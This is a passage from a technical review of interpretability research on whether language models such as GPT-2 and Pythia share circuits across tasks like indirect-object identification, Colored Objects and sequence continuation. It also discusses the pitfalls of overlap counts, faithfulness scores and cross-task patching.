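The change in the mover heads is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the rise in accuracy. The researchers directed the heads to colors they knew were wrong, and the negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so the intervention was bound to help. If inhibition heads can steer the mover heads on Colored Objects as they do in IOI, the intervention should also draw the mover heads away from the wrong colors, and it did. Their attention to wrong colors fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution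 to the correct answer roughly tripled. So GPT-2 medium has a working connection from inhibition heads to mover heads, but doesn't use it properly on this task.

By the strict definition, the two tasks share the first and last parts of a mechanism but not the middle. The detection heads that Merullo and colleagues single out are in layers 6 and 9, the content gatherers and inhibition heads are in layers 11 to 13, and the main mover heads are in layers 14 to 19. None of the three usual curve shapes fits this arrangement. The closest is a curve that dips in the middle and recovers, but the dip might not appear, because the residual stream at layer 12 still holds what the earlier layers wrote. If the curve were high throughout, a reader would conclude that the tasks share a mechanism and would miss the step that seems to explain most of the errors on Colored Objects.

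The tasks also share fewer heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as mover or negative mover heads on both tasks. The two tasks may therefore use a similar procedure even when their most important heads differ.

### Greater-than and capital cities

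Some pairs of tasks overlap by much less than 78%. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found "essentially no overlap in specific behaviors and heads" between greater-than and IOI. But in GPT-2 medium, three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit are also in the IOI circuit, and four are in the Colored Objects circuit.

The three heads that greater-than shares with IOI are induction heads, which match a repeated pattern in both tasks. The MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison and contribute almost nothing to the other two tasks. (Three in 18 is 17%, but the 78% is a share of both circuits combined. Counted that way, greater-than and IOI overlap by only about 7%.) These results fit the prediction of separate circuits at the first step, but Merullo and colleagues didn't then ablate one task's components and measure the effect on the other.

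They also looked at prompts like "The capital of France is". MLP blocks, mostly in the first half of the network, build up information about the country, and then attention heads extract the name of the capital. Four of the seven attention heads involved are mover heads from the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. The capitals task therefore differs from those two tasks in its early processing but shares part of their late processing. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which similarity is high in early layers and low in late ones.

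### Numerals, number words and months

Lan and colleagues chose much more similar tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months scattered through a repetitive text, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." To find each circuit, they went back and forth through the layers, replacing one component at a time with its average output on scrambled sequences. They kept a component if removing it lowered performance below 80% of the full model's.

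Four heads and several MLP blocks, above all MLP 9, turned out to be important for all three tasks. Lan and colleagues assign these roles to the heads and MLP 9:

- Head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) detects repetition in general, and these prompts contain a lot of it.
- Head 4.4 detects adjacent members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it linked the months to one another but not the numerals.
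- Head 7.11 passes this information to the last token.
- Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the next one.
- MLP 9 appears to do most of the work of finding the next member. On most prompts the correct answer didn't emerge until after this block, and removing it cut performance by more than 90%.

Removing any one of the four heads from the combined circuit reduced performance on every task, by 28% to 79%. The evidence that the heads do the same job across tasks is strongest for numerals and number words. Given a number, head 9.1 promotes the next one about 90% of the time, whether the number is a digit or a word. Given a month, it doesn't promote the next month but sometimes promotes an ordinal, such as "third" for "February". One speculative explanation is that the head may work with position in a sequence, and other components turn the result into a month.

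Lan and colleagues also ran each task with everything outside a given circuit ablated. These are the logit differences as a percentage of the full model's:

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

Sharing isn't symmetric. The numerals circuit is more than enough for the months task, but the months circuit does poorly on numerals. CKA can't show this asymmetry because its score for numerals and months is the same in either direction.

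The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks. A negative score means the model preferred repeating the last member to giving the next one. This version of the circuit included head 0.1 and every MLP block, including MLP 9, but lacked heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. MLP 9 therefore isn't sufficient without heads that supply the right information. The failure is good evidence that the IOI heads can't replace the sequence heads, but it doesn't rule out shared components, since head 0.1 matters for all four tasks.

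### Twelve tasks in GPT-2 small

These comparisons cover only a few tasks each. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to study which components GPT-2 small shares across twelve tasks. They labeled each unit (an attention head or one of an MLP block's two weight matrices) as universal, specific to a family of related tasks, specific to one task, or mixed. To test the labels causally, they restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with a set of units and measured how much the correct answer's logit advantage rose.

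They found a clear division by layer. Layers 0 to 2 contain nine universal heads, including head 0.1, and this set helped on all twelve tasks. Specialized heads are concentrated in layers 7 to 11. For example, two heads there, 9.1 and 10.7, improved both versions of greater-than and none of the other ten tasks. (Head 9.1 is also the one that Lan and colleagues found promoting the next number, so greater-than and sequence continuation appear to have at least that head in common.)

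Layers 3 to 6 have no attention heads with a family or task label, but they contain six of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, as well as head 4.4, which all three sequence tasks need. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that on IOI their method misses induction and duplicate-token heads that other methods find. Most of the IOI heads in these layers are of those two types, so this limitation may partly explain the missing labels.

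This study doesn't place IOI or Colored Objects in any family, or group them with each other. Six heads that Zhang and colleagues labeled as specific to IOI, including inhibition and mover heads, raised the IOI score by 0.67 but lowered the Colored Objects score by 0.53. This looks inconsistent with the 78% overlap, but the models, prompts and methods all differ. GPT-2 small also does poorly on Colored Objects, and a model that can't do a task well may have no proper circuit for it.

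In two of the tasks, GPT-2 small has to choose "he" or "she" to refer to someone mentioned earlier. Surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues found no heads dedicated to this. The most important units for these tasks were universal ones and heads that specialize in subject–verb agreement, numerical comparison or facts about countries. The agreement heads raised scores on the two pronoun tasks by 0.95 and 2.20, more than on the agreement tasks themselves (0.53 to 0.80). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model resolves pronouns by combining parts that have other uses.

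These results are the best available evidence that tasks in GPT-2 small share early processing and separate later, and they include causal tests. But if nine early heads help on all twelve tasks, even two unrelated tasks would share early processing, so we learn almost nothing about a particular pair from finding that it does. The pronoun tasks also depend on specialized heads from other tasks, so tasks can share late components too.

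The boundary of the universal group is uncertain, since lowering the cutoff for that label by 20% changed the labels of 36 of the 168 units, although the task families stayed fairly stable. The pattern of shared early layers and separate late layers also didn't carry over to Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. In that model, eight of the nine universal heads were in layers 9 and 10, with only weak causal support, and layers 0 to 4 had no universal or specialized heads. The pattern may be a fair first guess for GPT-2 small, but not for language models in general.

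### Moving a learned direction between tasks

Patching a whole head or layer transfers everything it encodes. To test a single variable more precisely, researchers can find a direction that carries it on task A, then check whether the same direction controls the answer on task B.

The usual method is distributed alignment search. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes it as swapping one learned subspace between two runs while leaving everything orthogonal to it unchanged. For a single direction $u$ of unit length, the new activation is

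$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(u^\top h_{\text{source}} - u^\top h_{\text{base}}\right)u,$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the prompt that the model is processing and $h_{\text{source}}$ from a prompt with a different value of the variable. The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only $u$, to make the model give the answer that the source value implies. The researcher then keeps $u$ fixed and repeats the swap on task B.

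This test can detect a difference that CKA misses. In the earlier example of orthogonal directions with a CKA of 1, swapping along task A's direction would have no effect on task B, because B's activations don't vary along it.

It also matters which task the source prompt comes from. If the source and base both come from task B, the swap works even if B encodes the property with the opposite sign from A, because the sign is reversed in both prompts. If the source comes from A and the base from B, the opposite sign would produce the wrong answer. Swapping across tasks is therefore a stricter test, and closer to what a component shared by both tasks would require.

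Mechanistic Validity's guide to cross-task overlap uses the version with both prompts from task B. It scores transfer as the share of trials in which the model gives the predicted answer, and treats anything above 0.8 as a shared causal encoding. The guide set this cutoff itself and reports no results to support it. It also suggests that if transfer works from A to B but not from B to A, task A's subspace contains task B's. Training may instead have found a worse direction on B, so it makes sense to check first that each direction works on its own task.

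*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) is a good model for this kind of test. In "I know what the man built", "what" belongs after "built", and a reader who has seen "what" expects the gap there. Questions, relative clauses and other constructions have similar gaps. The researchers learned a direction for this expectation from one construction and tested it on the others. They also trained on all but one construction and tested on the one left out. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), the study found evidence in Pythia-6.9B of a representation shared by seven constructions. The sharing was a matter of degree, since the constructions contributed unequally and transfer was stronger when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate.

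Intervening on a learned direction can succeed without showing that two tasks share a mechanism. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) repeats a warning that an unrestricted map from activations to variables can make any network fit any algorithm, so it uses a linear map. Even with a linear map, the direction may just promote a particular output token, especially in late layers. If both tasks have the same possible answers, such a direction would transfer between them even if they shared no processing before the output.

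*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) studies questions about beliefs, photographs and code that depend on noticing when a record differs from reality. The heads involved had similar effects on all three tasks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. For each of 22 heads, the researchers took the average difference between the two kinds of prompt on one task as a direction. These directions also steered the model on another task. As a useful control, the researchers assigned the same directions to the wrong heads, which changed the logits by no more than 1.

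In GPT-2 small, the closest thing to such a test starts from IOI. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) splits each inhibition head's output weight matrix into 64 one-dimensional parts. In each head, one or two parts had by far the strongest connection to a mover head. Setting the output of inhibition head 8.10 to a point along the direction of one of these strongly connected parts determined which name the mover head avoided. The direction encodes a position in the prompt rather than a particular name. A large value of one sign made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and a large value of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct.

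They then tested Laundry List, a task in which the model has to recall an item from a list. A three-dimensional subspace of the inhibition signal indexes positions in the list, and manipulating it often raised accuracy by more than 20%. As in the Colored Objects experiment, success under intervention shows only that the model *can* use the mechanism on the second task. But they also linked the model's ordinary mistakes to this subspace, which becomes crowded as the list grows. This is some evidence that GPT-2 small uses part of the IOI mechanism on Laundry List even without intervention.

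## When comparisons of circuits mislead as well

A researcher who doubts a similarity curve will probably check it by finding a circuit for each task and counting the components the circuits share. The researcher can then wrongly infer a shared mechanism from a large overlap, or separate circuits from a small one. Some of the clearest examples of these errors come from models other than GPT-2.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

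$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no components. The 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium is a Jaccard index of 0.78. An index of 0.5 can mean that two circuits of equal size share two thirds of their components, or that one circuit lies entirely inside another of twice its size. If each circuit is a random selection of a fraction $p$ of the model's components, the index averages about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 for circuits with a tenth of the components and 0.33 for circuits with half of them.

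### Components that almost every task needs

Li and Subramani studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's components by estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its prompts.

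As a matched random control, Li and Subramani drew a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks, and compared the accuracy after each ablation:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

Necessity was clearly positive for every task except Boolean logic. (This control is hard to build in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 MLP blocks. A circuit with more than six of them doesn't leave enough for a matched set.)

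But a component that every task needs would also pass this test. To find out whether a circuit was specific to its task, Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated the task's own circuit, and subtracted the average fall when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. These are the average gaps in percentage points:

| What the circuit consists of | EAP-IG | Relevance patching |
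|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The columns correspond to two methods for finding circuits. Both use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, which is much faster than patching components one at a time. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient at several points between a corrupted prompt and the original, while relevance patching changes how the gradient passes back through the model.

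When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, it made little difference which task's circuit was ablated. The main reason seems to be that the circuits contain the same MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a circuit with a tenth of the components has about 23. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are.

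An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without depending on the same neurons. That would explain why the neuron-level circuits were much more specific. But they were inconsistent from prompt to prompt. A task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. IOI was an exception to the specificity result, because ablating its neuron-level circuit didn't affect accuracy on IOI at all. This would make sense if these models, like GPT-2, perform IOI mainly through attention heads.

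The discovery method affected circuit overlap more than the task did. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, but the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. So if two tasks' circuits come from papers that used different methods, a low overlap may reflect the methods.

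Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of shared circuits, including those on GPT-2 by Merullo and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues, didn't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. That criticism seems too harsh for the comparison of IOI and Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues mostly counted attention heads, and the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium overlapped only about 7% with the greater-than circuit. Heads that every task needs therefore can't account for most of the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects.

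### Overlap and faithfulness in GPT-2 small

The alternative to counting components is to run one task's circuit on the other task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did both in GPT-2 small. A circuit is faithful to a task if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the score on the task (such as the logit difference), faithfulness is

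$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{fully corrupted model})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{fully corrupted model})}.$$

It is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the fully corrupted one. It can also fall outside that range.

They compared nine tasks, including IOI, subject–verb agreement and three versions of greater-than. For each task they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Every pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for heads and MLP blocks, even though most circuits had almost no faithfulness on other tasks. An overlap of 0.25 between two such circuits in GPT-2 small is therefore only the background level. For connections between components, the background level was lower, often between 0.05 and 0.15.

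Overlap did predict faithfulness across all the pairs, with a correlation of 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. But much of this comes from pairs with very high or very low overlap, where the result is expected. Moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming a category ("diamonds, and other") had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on categories. Since the Jaccard index is the same in both directions, it can't predict both results. The circuits for two versions of greater-than had a similar overlap of 0.64, yet each was highly faithful on the other version.

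The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it transfer. Another reason for the mismatch is that the Jaccard index counts all connections equally, though some matter far more than others. For example, the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block is often crucial, but two circuits can overlap almost completely even if one lacks it.

Faithfulness can also mislead, because a circuit can reproduce the model's score while leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative mover heads in IOI. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tried to avoid this by selecting connections with large effects in either direction, but they had no good way to check that a circuit was complete.

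### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap can be just as misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a task the same and varied only how common the words in the prompts were in the training data, which shouldn't matter. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. They used four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted a circuit from each of three separate sets of prompts. They did this in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

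The circuits consist of connections. ACDC, the method that finds them, goes through the model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output when its activation is replaced with the one from a corrupted prompt.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366. Anyone who had extracted only one circuit per band might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. But circuits from *the same* band had an index of only 0.385. Nearly all of the difference between bands would have appeared if the researchers had simply repeated the discovery on new prompts. (Pythia-160M has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small. Its two figures were 0.557 and 0.589.)

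They then used several tests to see whether the remaining difference had any effect on what the circuits could do:

- They ran each circuit on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits for common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. This looks like specialization, but the circuits for rarer words were also larger.
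- They took the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions and added the connections specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. The same number of random connections added 1 point. (The 76 points are the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections probably include everything outside the core and not only those unique to one band.)
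- They kept every connection that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In all the models above 70 million parameters, this larger core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The smallest model was often unable to do the task.

High transfer would mean little if these tests always produced it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained ten small Transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLP blocks. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the overlap between circuits was 0.21 across rules, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same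 rule. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

The study also used CKA to compare the residual stream of the full model with that of the model restricted to one circuit. The median similarity was at least 0.93 in every model, and at least 0.98 in models with up to one billion parameters. High similarity is much easier to get here than between two tasks, since both sides process the same prompts. The corrupted prompts also differ from the originals only in the last five words, so the restriction can't change any activation before those words. Still, CKA supported the right conclusion here, unlike the overlap of connections, which was misleading.

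The copying task has only one rule, so the study shows that low overlap can occur without separate mechanisms, not that it usually does. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, again in Pythia, and found the same broad transfer. They didn't test whether a shared connection carries different information at different tokens.

### One task, several mechanisms

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* questions our assumption so far that each task has one mechanism to find. The paper first tests mixtures of prompts from two tasks that a model handles differently. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. This circuit was mostly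 a combination of the two separate ones. Of its connections, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Mixtures in GPT-2 small gave similar results. Finding one faithful circuit for two pooled tasks therefore doesn't show that the tasks share a mechanism.

The researchers then wrote variants of the same task, such as IOI with three people instead of two or with letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others. They counted a failure if the circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. These are the numbers of pairs:

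| | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small, sequence completion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three models and four tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

When transfer works in only one direction, one variant may require everything the other does plus something extra, or the two may have different mechanisms that share some parts. Some failures may also come from circuit discovery, because the noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within a task.

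Overlap would have been little help in sorting these pairs. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

An earlier study of IOI in GPT-2 small seems to contradict these results. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" to the usual IOI prompts, so that both names occur twice. A model that works by suppressing the repeated name should do poorly on these prompts, but GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" the higher probability about 89% of the time. The circuit they found for this variant contained every component of the original IOI circuit, and 92% of the connections overlapped. For a variant with "Mary" three times, the overlap was 85%.

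They also ran the original circuit on the new prompts. These are the average logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Original IOI circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. On ordinary IOI prompts, only the second "John" needs a path through the heads that detect repetition, so the test ablates the paths from every other token. On the new prompts, this hides the repetition of "Mary", so the inhibiting heads receive a signal only about "John". They suppress that name, which happens to give the right answer. In the full model, one of these heads (8.6) splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

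The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The same heads can serve several variants through somewhat different connections, so a circuit for one variant may not explain another even when all its components reappear in the other's circuit. The studies also tested different variants and used different discovery methods.

If GPT-2 handles some IOI prompts differently from others, a single similarity curve for all of them also mixes the mechanisms, so it seems safer to plot each variant separately.

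### Right answers through the wrong pathway

Patching between tasks avoids the problems of counting components, but a patch can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so they didn't change the models' answers, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

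One task was to choose "he" or "she" for a person such as a king. On this task, distributed alignment search, which learns a direction that controls the answer, often found the planted pathways instead of the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2 small, with the three types of planted pathway that pushed neurons outside their normal range, 90% to 95% of the method's successes on this task came mostly from the planted pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most about 7%. When Liu and Chen penalized unusual activity in later layers during training, the share on the pronoun task fell below 5%.

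Checking whether the altered activation looked unusual didn't catch these cases. On the pronoun task, activations that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to ordinary activations than those that succeeded through the real mechanism. Looking at what happened afterward worked better. Liu and Chen limited each neuron in the later MLP blocks to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.

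In unmodified GPT-2 small, this test found no reliance on abnormal activity among successful patches of a full activation, and found it in at most 0.8% of the successes for any other standard intervention. (In Qwen2.5-7B, it found such reliance in about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions.) But the test detected almost none of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range. Liu and Chen also swapped activations only between prompts for the same task. A patch from IOI into a different task may take the model further from its normal states, so the low rate might not apply.

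### How to make the comparison more reliable

The following rules address most of these problems:

- **State the level of detail.** "The circuits overlap by 60%" means little unless readers know whether the figure counts heads, MLP blocks, connections or neurons, and which method found them. The same goes for tests of a circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outputs of the components in the strict core, instead of only the selected connections, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.
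- **Repeat the discovery.** Run the same method on at least three fresh sets of prompts for each task, and keep what appears in most of the runs. The overlap between runs on one task is the ceiling for the overlap between tasks. If two runs on IOI have a Jaccard index of 0.45, then 0.40 between IOI and another task is no sign of separate circuits.
- **Include an unrelated third task.** To compare IOI with a list-recall task in GPT-2 small, for example, one could add greater-than. If IOI overlaps as much with greater-than as with list recall, the overlap is probably background. The same control works for interventions: ablating the greater-than circuit should do less damage to IOI than ablating the list-recall circuit does, if the other two tasks really share something. It would be better still to use several unrelated tasks, since any one of them may share a part with IOI by accident.
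- **Prefer transfer tests to overlap counts.** Run each circuit on the other task, in both directions, and use circuits of similar size, because larger ones tend to transfer better. A faithfulness well above 1 is a warning as much as a low one, since the circuit may be getting its answers from the way the test ablates everything else.
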